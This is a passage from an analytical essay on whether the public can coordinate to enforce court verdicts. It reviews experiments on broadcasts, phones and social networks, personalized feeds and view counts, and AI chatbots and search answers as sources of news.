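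| Thinks neighbours see it as a serious problem | +0.65 to +0.66 |
| Expects the next generation of men to be less violent | −0.42 to −0.48 |
| Would teach children to share housework equally | +16 points |
| Would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | +20 points |
| Signed a petition for a support group | +20 points |

The CD had no detectable effect compared with receiving nothing, even though its script told listeners what other people thought, for instance that the citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong. The message did have an effect when people heard it where their neighbours could hear it too. The largest clear change was in second-order beliefs, meaning what people thought their neighbours believed.

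Unexpectedly, the public broadcast made people more pessimistic about future violence. Arias suggests that villagers may have learned together that violence was common as well as wrong, and the story gave them no way to act on it. They may also have expected a backlash from some men as more women spoke out. Publicly announcing that a rule has been broken might have a similar side effect, because everyone also learns that people break it.

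People who could hear the loudspeaker but had not been invited to the cafeteria also changed their perceptions of the village, but there was weaker evidence that their attitudes and actions changed. Only about a quarter of invited households sent anyone to the cafeteria, so the invitation may have influenced many of them mainly by letting them know that others would be listening.

The study's weak point is that Arias randomized the invitations and the CDs but not who could hear the loudspeaker, which depended on the slopes. The comparison between public and private listening is therefore also a comparison between two parts of the village. However, households in the two areas were similar on the available measures, and the results held among homes within 300 metres of the town hall. People who had heard a public broadcast may also have become more careful about what they told an interviewer.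 That would still be an effect of publicity, but a more superficial one than a change in how they treat a neighbour.

### Phones, social networks and protest

In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) studied mobile coverage and protest across Africa from 1998 to 2012, dividing the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide. Coverage might have been linked to protest only because it expanded in cities, where people were already more likely to protest. To test whether coverage itself caused protests, they used differences in lightning, which damages phone equipment. Areas with more lightning gained coverage more slowly.

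Mobile phone coverage increased protests only when the economy was doing badly and people had a grievance to act on. When national growth fell by 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none.

Manacorda and Tesei used survey data to look at why. If the share of fellow citizens who protested rose by 10 percentage points, a person's own probability of protesting rose by about 6.5 points. Taken at face value, this means that if an event directly brings out an extra 1% of the population, their example brings out another 0.65%, whose example brings out another 0.42%, and so on, until the total approaches 2.9%. Phone owners appeared to respond more strongly than others both to a bad economy and to other people's participation. Manacorda and Tesei interpret the first as the effect of better information and the second as the effect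 of better coordination, so their study supports both mechanisms.

It is weaker evidence about publicity, because most of the growth in coverage was in basic phones, which carry calls and text messages from one person to another. Private messages can evidently help people mobilize, which the theory allows when the penalty for acting alone is low enough.

Evidence from Russia points more firmly to coordination. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied the protests that followed fraud in the parliamentary elections of December 2011. Pavel Durov launched VK, the country's dominant social network, in 2006, and its first users were mostly people who had studied at Saint Petersburg State University when he did. Their friends and relatives joined too, so their home towns took up VK sooner. The researchers used this chance difference between cities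 to estimate that 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

Cities with more VK users gave the ruling party more votes, and a few weeks before the election their residents were less likely to say they were ready to protest. VK therefore did not seem to increase protest by turning people against the government. Its effect on protest was larger in bigger cities and appeared only once use had passed a certain level. Both patterns are consistent with people needing to find one another before they protest.

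Enikolopov and colleagues also looked at cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook. They measured the division as the probability that two randomly chosen users belonged to different networks, which is 50% if the networks are equally popular and 18% if one has 90% of the users. For a given number of users, more divided cities had fewer protests, although the effect was statistically significant only in larger cities. People discussed the fraud widely on both networks, so users of either could learn about it. This is rare field evidence that splitting an audience can reduce joint action even if everyone gets much the same news.

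This evidence does not prove that the split between networks affected protest through second-order beliefs. People on separate networks may simply have found it harder to agree on a time and place, and the study's own model deals mainly with such logistics. Cities that preferred one network might also have differed in other ways that affect protest.

Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported in an online corrigendum that their Russian estimates had used wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities. With the right coordinates, two of their control variables, the distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg, became almost identical. The estimated link between Durov's fellow students and VK use then fell from 0.132 to 0.029 and was no longer statistically significant. They argued that the drop was a technical result of including both distances, and replacing straight-line distances with driving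 distances restored the results. The direct association between the students' home towns and protest held after the coordinates were corrected, even without this change. The repair is reasonable, but the findings deserve somewhat less confidence if they depend on how one measures distance.

Davide Cantoni and colleagues found the opposite response in Hong Kong, where protesters were less inclined to turn out if they expected more of others to do so. This is the free-riding problem that arises when people who stay at home share in the benefits. Making a verdict and its supporters more visible could therefore reduce turnout in some places, and nobody has established which conditions produce which response.

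### How a ruling changes opinion

Researchers who study courts have mostly tested whether rulings persuade people. In *The Supreme Court, the Media, and Public Opinion*, Linos and Twist (2016) examined two decisions that the US Supreme Court issued in June 2012. One upheld the requirement in President Obama's health care law that people buy insurance. The other upheld the part of an Arizona law that required police to check the immigration status of people they stopped and reasonably suspected of being in the country illegally. The researchers surveyed a national sample of 1,000 people in May and interviewed them again within days of the rulings.

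In the second interview, some respondents received no further information. The others learned that the Court had upheld the measure, and some of them also read either an argument from the majority or arguments from both sides. In the health care case, the opposing argument came from the dissenting judges. The researchers also had students classify that day's evening news on six television networks as supportive or critical of the rulings, then matched these classifications to the programmes respondents said they watched.

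Only people who received one-sided messages in the Court's favour, whether from the experiment or from their usual news programme, moved towards its position. People who heard both sides tended to keep their existing view. Latino respondents were an exception, since their support for the Arizona measure fell after the ruling. Linos and Twist also found that journalists treated the Court with unusual deference. ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN presented the rulings with mostly favourable comment, and even Fox News and MSNBC included the majority's reasoning when they criticised a decision.

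In these cases, a reasonable argument for the other side was enough to cancel the Court's influence on opinion, so a counter-narrative may not need to be more convincing than the original message. But the study measured support for a policy, not acceptance that a ruling is binding. A person can dislike compulsory insurance as much as they did before the ruling and still expect everyone to buy it.

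Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck came closer to measuring that expectation. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, they followed 1,063 people through the Court's June 2015 decision guaranteeing same-sex couples the right to marry. After the ruling, participants perceived more support for same-sex marriage among other Americans than they had before, but their own opinions did not change, according to members of the research group writing in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* In a separate controlled experiment, telling participants that a favourable ruling was likely changed both their perception of norms and their own attitudes.

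The 2015 result fits the theory that a court can coordinate people without persuading them. But the whole country heard about the decision at once, so no comparison group learned of it privately. Celebrations and news coverage may have changed perceptions as much as the ruling did.

### When an executive defies a court

In September 2025 the Marquette Law School Poll (2025) found that 84% of Americans thought a president must obey a Supreme Court ruling. Yet 55% believed that the Court was going out of its way to avoid rulings that President Trump might refuse to obey. If they are right, the Court is showing the caution that makes David Law's theory hard to test on court records.

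Fewer people say they would act against officials who defy the Court. Verasight's *A slim majority of Americans would not vote for officials defying the Supreme Court* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 55% said they were unlikely to vote for an official who had refused to follow a Supreme Court decision. Only 9% said they were likely to, but 25% were neutral and 11% were unsure.

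Experiments give a mixed picture of how far party loyalty weakens such reactions. *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson, 2025) studied how the public responds to courts that rule against an executive. Grossmann described the finding as potentially optimistic when introducing an interview with the three researchers (*Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, 2025): Americans respond well to courts that strike down executive action, and partisanship does not seem to interfere. All three still saw risks in practice.

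Attacks on the courts produced a more partisan response. In *The Costs of Court Curbing*, Driscoll and Nelson showed Americans descriptions of politicians who proposed to weaken a court. They found some evidence that voters punish such politicians, mostly among people who thought highly of the court, but voters could be more lenient towards a politician from their own party. These lenient voters resemble group B in Weingast's model, who keep quiet because the transgression benefits them. In *Executives Strike Back*, another survey experiment, Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming (2024) found that the public sometimes supports an executive who threatens not to comply with a court.

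An executive can also disguise its defiance of a court. In Germany, Driscoll, Krehbiel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Excuses*, tested several reasons an official might give for failing to carry out a policy. People were slightly more sympathetic to a lack of resources than to an objection of principle, and an appeal to the pandemic did not make them more forgiving. This suggests that "we are still working on it" is a slightly safer reply to a court than "we refuse". It also leaves the public unsure whether the executive has defied the court.

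Publicizing defiance could backfire if people conclude that it is normal. Researchers tested this in three national survey experiments that included a real estimate of how often Colombian officials fail to obey court orders protecting constitutional rights. Respondents widely regarded that rate as highly unacceptable, according to a summary by Poliscidata, a catalogue of political science data. This is reassuring about people's private judgement, but someone who finds widespread defiance outrageous may still see little point in resisting it.

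Publicity may also hurt an unpopular court. Poliscidata's *Scrutiny Weakens Courts?* summarizes Krehbiel's argument that public awareness undermines such courts because it puts electoral pressure on governments to defy them. A government might comply with an obscure ruling from an unpopular court but defy a well-known one to please voters.

### Cheap acts and costly ones

Most of the actions in these studies carried little risk. Thomas and colleagues' participants risked a modest profit, villagers in Quialana signed a petition, and survey respondents said how they might vote. Protesters in Russia and Africa took greater risks, but those studies compared places with more or less access to a technology, rather than people who learned of an event publicly with people who learned of the same event privately.

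This leaves a gap in the evidence for coordination-based enforcement where evidence matters most. In the regime-change game, people depend most on a public signal when they stand to lose a lot by resisting, and a petition drive cannot show how they behave in that case.

None of these experiments varies whether people know that others have heard a real verdict and then measures whether they refuse an unlawful order, leave a job or give up a valuable contract. The survey experiments on defiance record each person's own reaction but not what that person expects others to do. They also sample ordinary adults, although enforcement may depend on a few thousand officials, lawyers and company directors who know one another and have far more to lose.

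## What personalized feeds do to shared audiences

In the village in Oaxaca, anyone who could hear the loudspeaker knew that their neighbours could probably hear it too. People using a personalized feed cannot tell whether others are seeing the same posts, because the platform picks and orders posts separately for each user. Two people who open the same app at the same moment may see much the same posts or entirely different ones.

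Feeds could fragment both exposure to a verdict and second-order beliefs about who else has seen it, but researchers have studied exposure far more.

### How a feed is assembled

A platform typically builds a feed in three steps. It first gathers candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from accounts they don't. A model then uses the user's past behaviour to predict how likely they are to like, reply to, share or keep watching each post. Finally, the platform combines these predictions into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

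Suppose a platform ranks posts by how likely each user is to like or reply to them, and counts a reply as ten likes. Maria often argues about politics online, so the platform's model gives her a 5% chance of liking a report on a court ruling and a 2% chance of replying to it. The report scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.25. A football clip, with a 12% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, scores 0.17, so Maria sees the report first. Her neighbour Tom never replies to political posts. The model gives him a 2% chance of liking the report and a 0.1% chance of replying, so it scores only 0.03, and he stops scrolling long before he reaches it.

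Maria can't see Tom's score or his feed. She also can't tell whether the report reached her because it is the biggest story in the country or because she tends to read about courts. If she had seen it on the front page of a newspaper, she would have known that all the paper's other readers had been given the same headline.

### Where people now get their news

For decades after the Second World War, ABC, CBS and NBC supplied most of the television news that Americans watched, and they broadcast their main bulletins in the early evening. A viewer who saw a Supreme Court ruling lead the bulletin could assume that much of the country was seeing it too.

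In *The Hardest Part Is Always People*, González-Bailón (2026) writes that the newswire, which sent reports to newspapers by telegraph, enabled both national and local papers to create a shared public understanding of events as they unfolded. Readers in different towns could learn of the same events at about the same time, even though they bought different papers.

Social media and video networks are now the most widely used source of news, at 54% on average across 48 markets, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which is based on a survey of about 97,500 people. Use of these networks has changed little since 2020, and they took the lead mainly because other sources declined.

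| Share of respondents | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use television news | 65% (2020) | 52% |
| Use news organizations' websites and apps | 63% (2020) | 51% |
| Name social media and video networks as their main source | 22% (2021) | 30% |
| Get news only from social media and video networks | 6% (2020) | 12% |
| Are very or extremely interested in news | 59% (2021) | 46% |
| Are casual or passive users of news | 16% (2021) | 25% |

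A modest fall in each person's use of a source can cause a larger fall in shared use. If people chose their sources independently, the chance that two random people both use television news would have dropped from 42% in 2020 to 27% in 2026. The real figures will differ because families watch together and people of the same age have similar habits, but shared use has probably still fallen more steeply than viewing.

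Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok told the Reuters Institute that they generally see news there only when they are online for other reasons. A clear majority of all respondents also said that when, where and how often they follow the news varies. When viewers watched a bulletin at a fixed hour, they knew roughly when everyone else was learning the news. People without a routine no longer have that clue.

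Some of the sharpest differences are between age groups. More than half of 18- to 24-year-olds get their news mainly from social media, video networks or AI chatbots, while television is still the main source for people aged 45 and over. Some people do not follow even major events such as a war. In a US poll in late March 2026, the share of under-35s who were not following the war in Iran at all was as large as the share who mainly followed it on news websites and apps.

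These figures describe where people look for news, which is only a rough guide to what they see. Many people use social media to follow established broadcasters and newspapers, so a television viewer and a TikTok user may learn of a ruling from the same clip. People who get news from online creators use more traditional media than the average respondent, and only 3% of respondents rely on creators alone.

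Trust in news has fallen along with shared use. In the survey, 37% of respondents say they trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the question was first asked in 2015. The share is 25% in the United States and 15% among Americans on the political right. But trust in the most widely used news brands has held up better than trust in news overall. So someone might believe their own news bulletin's report of a verdict but doubt that people who follow other sources have heard an honest version.

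### How far apart political audiences are

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what the platform X, formerly Twitter, showed people, which are better evidence than survey questions of how much two people's feeds have in common. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and changed the order. Several hundred users installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both feeds.

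| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative share of political posts, Democrats' feeds | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Conservative share of political posts, Republicans' and Independents' feeds | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |

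Democrats saw very few conservative posts even in the chronological feed, which showed only accounts they had chosen to follow. The algorithm slightly raised the conservative share for both groups, which gave Democrats more exposure to the other side. Among posts by activists, however, it favoured those from the user's own side. On this evidence, users' choices of whom to follow separated the two political audiences more than ranking did.

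Ranking may even bring audiences together in one respect. A typical post in the algorithmic feed had more than twenty times as many likes as one in the chronological feed, so users of the algorithmic feed were probably seeing posts that many other people had also seen. This is only indirect evidence of overlap, since two posts with 933 likes each may have reached completely different people.

But the algorithm cut the share of posts from news organizations by more than half, and these accounts are the most likely to report a verdict plainly. People who see more of the same jokes and fewer of the same court reports have more in common, but they are no better able to act on a ruling. They may still hear of the ruling from activists, who are more likely to add their own interpretation.

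### Experiments that changed people's feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a set of experiments. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), they replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting users with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and level of polarization did not detectably change.

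Other experiments in the set gave similar results. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) put their main finding in their paper's title, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Attitudes did not change when researchers reduced content from people who shared a user's politics, or when they reduced reshared posts, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andy Guess, one of the researchers.

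Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off was a poor way to measure the effects it had already had. For about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 X users in the United States to a feed with or without the algorithm. Some participants switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept their existing feed.

Switching the algorithmic feed off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study, but switching it on moved people towards conservative positions. The share of responses describing the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, for example because they were contrary to the rule of law, rose from about 20% to 25%. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. People who switched the algorithm on began following conservative activists it showed them,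 and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already found.

This explanation could also reconcile the results with Meta's, though other explanations are possible. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. They were slightly older and better educated than the others. Reweighting the sample to remove such measured differences left the results intact, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also respond to it differently.

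The finding about the Trump investigations matters most for verdicts because it concerns whether people accept a legal process. The change in views seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, so the feed may have fragmented beliefs about the investigations. Affective polarization, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, did not detectably change, so a study that measured only hostility between parties would have missed the change in views.

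In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did change such feelings by targeting particular posts. They recruited X users in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 completed the ten-day study. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of an average feed.

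The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and inserted more of them into the feeds of another. The first group saw 91% fewer than its control group, and the second saw 23% more. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than its control group, and the second ended it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that these changes equal roughly three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. The study did not follow participants long enough to show whether the change lasts.

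These experiments changed individual participants' feeds while nearly everyone else's stayed the same. That is a sensible way to measure persuasion, but it can't show what happens to common knowledge when a whole country moves from broadcasts to feeds. A participant switched to a chronological feed still lives among people with algorithmic ones and has no new reason to think that others have seen the same things. Feeds could therefore seriously damage second-order beliefs even if the experiments find no effect on attitudes. Neither of the X experiments reports what participants thought other people had seen.

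### Steering a public by choosing who reads what

Theory can address the effect on a whole public, but only under some strong assumptions. In *Platform-Induced Coordination*, Chitiva and Hernández (2026) model a platform that decides who sees which posts but cannot write, edit or delete them. Its users lean left or right and tend to write posts that match. Each user chooses how strongly to take part in, for example, a right-leaning campaign. Users want their choice to suit their own leaning and the general mood, which is the sum of everyone's posts, but also to stay close to what other people do.

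Let h, between 0 and 1, be how much a user cares about staying close to others, and let r be the share of other users who know about a post. If h were 0, a reader would give full weight, 1, to what the post reveals about the general mood. A reader who wants to match others must allow for those who haven't seen it. If everyone who has seen the post gives it weight w, the average weight among the others is rw, so the reader's best choice is (1 − h) + hrw. In equilibrium this must equal w, which gives:

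w = (1 − h)/(1 − hr)

| Share of others who know about the post (r) | Weight if h = 0.5 | Weight if h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 |

When people care a lot about matching each other, a post that reaches 90% of them has only about half as much influence on each reader as one that reaches everyone. A platform that hides a report of a verdict from some people could therefore also weaken its influence on those who read it.

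Chitiva and Hernández prove that total participation depends only on how many people see each post. The platform maximizes right-leaning participation by showing every right-leaning post to everyone and every left-leaning post only to its author, and minimizes it by doing the reverse.

In the model, total participation does not depend on who the readers are, but polarization, measured as the variance of people's actions, does. In one example with four users, the platform shows a left-leaning user's post to one more person. Total participation falls by the same amount whoever that person is. Polarization rises by about 14% if the person is the other left-leaning user, and falls by about 4% or 7% if the person is one of the two right-leaning users, depending on which. A regulator could therefore require a less divisive feed without interfering with the platform's own goal.

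Chitiva and Hernández show that polarization can be higher when users see only the other side's posts (a crossed feed) than when they see only their own side's (an echo chamber). In their example, which has three users on each side, polarization is 0.51 in the crossed feed and 0.43 in the echo chamber.

The gap between the two sides is almost identical in both cases, so the difference comes from within each side. In the echo chamber, three right-leaning users see the same three posts and act almost identically. In the crossed feed, each reacts to their own post, which the other two can't see. The example assumes that people care much more about the general mood than about their own leaning. When their own leaning matters more, the echo chamber is more polarized than the crossed feed.

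An echo chamber may be a good place to coordinate, because its members have all seen the same things and can predict each other. Separation from the other side may do little harm if one side is large enough to make a ruler back down by itself and its members accept the verdict, but it could make the effort fail if success requires both sides, as in Weingast's game.

The model's assumptions limit how far these results apply to real feeds. It assumes that users see how many people each post has reached and draw no conclusions from what the platform leaves out. Chitiva and Hernández acknowledge that their equilibrium would no longer hold if users understood how the platform chose their feeds. The model also has no threshold that participation must reach, so it always has a single outcome and can't produce the sudden success or failure of the regime-change game.

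### What people infer from silence

People also learn what others know by talking to them. Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, using 500 agents in a network of tight clusters with a few links between them. The agents choose between competing pieces of information, such as rival slang terms. Each agent has a second-order belief about each piece, scored from −1 to +1 by how certain the agent is that others know it.

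At each step, one agent sends a neighbour a piece of information, usually one that it thinks is widely known. The neighbour accepts or rejects it, and is more likely to accept if it also thinks the information is widely known. The reply may fail to reach the sender, who must then decide how to interpret the missing reply. Both agents update their scores, and the simulation runs for at least a million steps.

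Ye and colleagues compared two settings. In the "offline" one, 10% of replies go missing and senders treat silence as rejection, as people often do face to face. In the "online" one, half of the replies go missing and senders treat silence as neutral. With two pieces of information to choose from, the offline population typically ended with a single common ground and the online population with about two. With sixteen pieces, the offline population averaged about two common grounds and the online population about twelve.

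Missing replies were not the main cause of the fragmentation. When senders treated silence as rejection, losing more replies made a single common ground more likely, because the mistaken rejections quickly eliminated most alternatives. When senders treated silence as acceptance and had eight or sixteen options, common ground could collapse. With nothing to correct them, agents went on believing that others knew what they knew.

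A person who posts about a ruling and hears nothing back also has to interpret the silence, and may assume that everyone already knows or that nobody cares. The model suggests that such assumptions can affect a whole population. But Ye and colleagues chose the model's settings to represent typical conversations rather than estimating them from data. The competing items in the model are also equally good, so the population could settle on a counter-narrative as easily as on the ruling.

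The simulation has no broadcaster either. Ye and colleagues note that a central authority can establish common ground, as when an electoral commission declares a winner. A court tries to do the same. Because their model leaves out such announcements, it is more relevant to what happens after one has failed to settle the matter.

### How a public learns about itself

Agents in these models are isolated individuals, but people who enforce a verdict often belong to organizations. *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) builds on the philosopher John Dewey's view that a public forms when people affected by a problem recognize it and act together. It defines a public by the relationship between its members and by the feedback loops, technological or not, that let them understand themselves as a collective.

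One example is the long dispute over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the discussion at first, but patients and donor families later joined it. They disagreed about what was fair, and reaching a compromise took a decade. The same people kept meeting throughout, and by the end most could accept the result, though not everyone was happy with it.

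On this view, a feed delivers news and is also one way people learn what kind of public they belong to. If each person's feed shows a different selection of other people, each may form a different picture of the same public. Members of an association who meet regularly can check that picture. Pakistan's lawyers, for instance, could see which colleagues had stopped appearing in court.

Organizations of this kind take years to build, but a verdict may need support within weeks. Farrell and Han's argument is therefore most encouraging where the relevant public already exists when the overseer rules, as it may among judges, civil servants or members of a profession. It is less encouraging for a verdict that depends on millions of consumers who share no organization.

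### Whether division is worse than falsehood

Abiri and Buchheim (2022) argue in *Beyond True and False* that digital media can divide a society into groups that trust different authorities on matters of fact. These authorities include scientists, doctors, journalists and courts. They see this division, rather than false information, as the main harm of fake news, since lies have always been part of politics. In their example, a quarter of Americans still believed in 2021 that the 2020 election was stolen, after platforms had put great effort into checking and removing false claims. Fact-checking can't help much if the people it is meant for think the fact-checkers are liars.

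This kind of division harms a court more than an isolated false belief does. Someone who is wrong about one ruling may change their mind when they read it, unless they think the judges always lie and so discount every ruling in advance. Abiri and Buchheim point out that many policies, such as vaccination campaigns, need voluntary cooperation and suffer when people distrust the experts behind them. Coordination-based enforcement depends even more on voluntary cooperation.

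Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little sign of filter bubbles, in which people supposedly see only views like their own. Platformer's *Three social media narratives we can probably retire* reported on a meta-analysis with similar findings. According to the Niskanen Center, the Meta research did find that some conservative Facebook users were in a bubble, but it left uncertain how much the algorithm was to blame for polarization.

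These findings mostly concern exposure, while Abiri and Buchheim worry about belief. A person can see reports from both sides every day and trust only one side. The very low trust in news among right-leaning Americans would be a problem for courts even if everyone saw the same feed. The evidence weakens the claim that feeds cause the division by hiding the other side, but it doesn't show that the division is harmless or that platforms have no part in it.

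Abiri and Buchheim may still overstate how much agreement a verdict needs, because it can be a focal point even for people who distrust the court: they comply because they expect others to. The danger is greatest when the distrustful group is large enough, or holds enough important positions, to make everyone else doubt that people will comply.

### Whether view counts restore what ranking hides

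Platforms often show how many people have viewed or liked a post, and some list the topics attracting the most attention. These counts and lists could supply some of the second-order information that ranking hides. The users in Chitiva and Hernández's work can respond to a post's reach only because they know it. Chitiva and Hernández also cite research finding that visible likes and shares move people towards what their peers appear to be doing.

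Everyone who sees a post can also see its view count, and knows that other readers can see it too. If the count on a report of a ruling shows that the report has reached most of the country, its readers have something close to a public signal.

In practice, view counts are hard to interpret. Suppose a country has 60 million adults, and five separate reports of a court ruling have 12 million views each. Even if no report counts anyone twice and every viewer is an adult in that country, the total audience could be anywhere from 12 million, if the same people saw all five, to 60 million, if nobody saw more than one. A reader can't tell from the counts whether the ruling has reached half the public. People who saw a report in its first hour also saw a much lower count, and may never return to check it.

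A list of trending topics avoids some of these difficulties because it can combine many posts about the same event. If everyone in a country gets the same list and knows that everyone does, it works much like a front page. If the platform tailors the list to each user's location and interests, a reader can no longer assume that others have seen the ruling on it. The ranking also doesn't show whether people accept the ruling. It may be at the top because people are ridiculing the judges, and a reader who sees only the ranking might conclude that the public either supports the court or is about to abandon it.

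A platform could solve the overlap problem by counting each person once across all reports of a ruling, then showing everyone in the country the same total. Readers would still have to trust the platform's count, even when the ruling was against the platform itself.

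## AI answers and summaries as a source of news

A person who wants to know whether a court has ruled against the government can now ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed. Several writers argue that this could bring people's beliefs closer together, because a chatbot tends to give the same basic facts to anyone who asks. But the answer usually arrives in a private conversation, so the person may learn about the ruling without seeing who else knows about it.

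### Who gets news from AI

Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% of respondents in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% call a chatbot their main source. Most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette reports that use is not rising in Britain or the United States.

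Chatbots mostly attract people who already follow the news. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use them, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Use is also higher among the youngest respondents (17%) than the oldest (5%). The most common use, reported by 42% of users, is asking a follow-up question, and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. Chatbots may therefore matter less for announcing news than for explaining afterwards what it means and whether to believe it.

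Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else. When a chatbot's answer convinces a user, most people around them would therefore not find it convincing and may not act on it.

AI summaries above search results also reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. Google offers these summaries, called AI Overviews, in every market the Reuters Institute surveyed except France. It switches them off for some news searches, especially those about breaking stories. Someone who searches for a verdict on the day it comes out will probably see news reports, while a more general question a few weeks later, such as whether the government can appeal, is more likely to bring up a summary.

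Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the source, compared with 19% from search engines. Only 9% use chatbots for news, so the 4% is nearly half of those users, if people report their habits accurately.

### How an answer is put together

A language model is trained on text collected before a certain date, so it has no information about later events unless it can look them up. Most systems that answer news questions use retrieval-augmented generation. They search a collection of articles for those that best match the question and pass them to the language model, which combines them into one answer, usually with links.

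Two people who ask about the same ruling can get different answers if they word the question differently or if their systems search different collections. The model may also summarize the same articles differently. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) put more than 11,000 real queries to five search systems and found that the sources, summaries and wording for the same query could differ between systems. The systems favored certain sources, and did so more strongly when they turned those sources into an answer.

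### The Washington Post experiment

The best evidence on whether AI answers give people more in common comes from a test that The Washington Post ran on its website. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 37,561 readers who searched the site between 1 October and 7 November 2024. The newspaper randomly assigned each reader to one of two groups at their first search. One group of 26,639 readers saw the usual ranked list of articles, and the other 10,922 also saw an AI answer above the list, citing up to five articles from the same archive.

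Lee and colleagues used software to sort the archive into 58 topics. They defined "shared information" as information on the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary-search group. Each article or answer counts as one unit, so an article that is 60% about shared topics adds 0.6 to a reader's total.

| | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 |
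| Information on other topics per reader | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Readers reached by shared information | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| The same, counting only opened articles | 36.9% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Share of a reader's information on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |

Shared information per reader rose by 69%. The proportion of readers who received at least one article or answer mainly about a shared topic rose from 37% to 55%. The chance that two readers picked at random from the same group both received shared information rose from about 14% to 31%, though it may have been on different topics.

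Readers also read about a wider range of topics. The effective number of topics per reader rose by about one. This measure is four for someone who reads equally about four topics, and lower if one dominates. Readers could have both more in common and more variety because they received 82% more information in total. They searched 29% more often, and each search gave them 41% more. Information on other topics grew faster than shared information, so the shared part of the total fell from about 50% to 46%.

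The gain in reach comes entirely from answers that appeared on the screen. If we count only articles that readers opened, shared information reached slightly fewer people in the AI group. We can't tell from the records whether anyone read an answer, so a reader who scrolled past one still counts as having consumed it.

The experiment also measured topics rather than claims. Lee and colleagues inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited and did not analyse its text. Two readers' answers could cite the same articles but give different impressions of who had won a case, and the readers would still count as sharing information. Such disagreement was less likely than on the open web because both groups were searching one newspaper's archive. A system that searches the whole web might base one person's answer on a court reporter's article and another's on a press release from one side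 in the case.

The random assignment had a small flaw. The proportion of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the two groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for these differences changed the results only slightly.

The main limit for coordination-based enforcement is that nobody asked readers what they thought others had seen. The results page didn't show this either, so a reader who learned of a ruling from an AI answer had no more reason to expect others to act on it than one who had found an article alone.

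### The argument that AI brings beliefs together

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews divides communication technologies into "converging" ones, which bring people's views of reality closer together, and "diverging" ones, which pull them apart. Network television is the main example of a converging technology. In the mid-1960s, 90% of American television sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts. Matthews thinks social media is a diverging technology and language models are a converging one.

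The leading example is a shooting in January 2026, which Matthews's post misdates to 2025. Jonathan Ross, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement agent, killed Renee Good while she was driving in Minneapolis. The investor Paul Graham commented on the killing on X, and many conservatives attacked him, including some whom X's owner, Elon Musk, had brought to the post. People in the replies asked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to analyse the evidence. Grok answered that Good had not been trying to run Ross over and that Ross had not been justified in using lethal force. Many of Musk's followers had wanted different answers.

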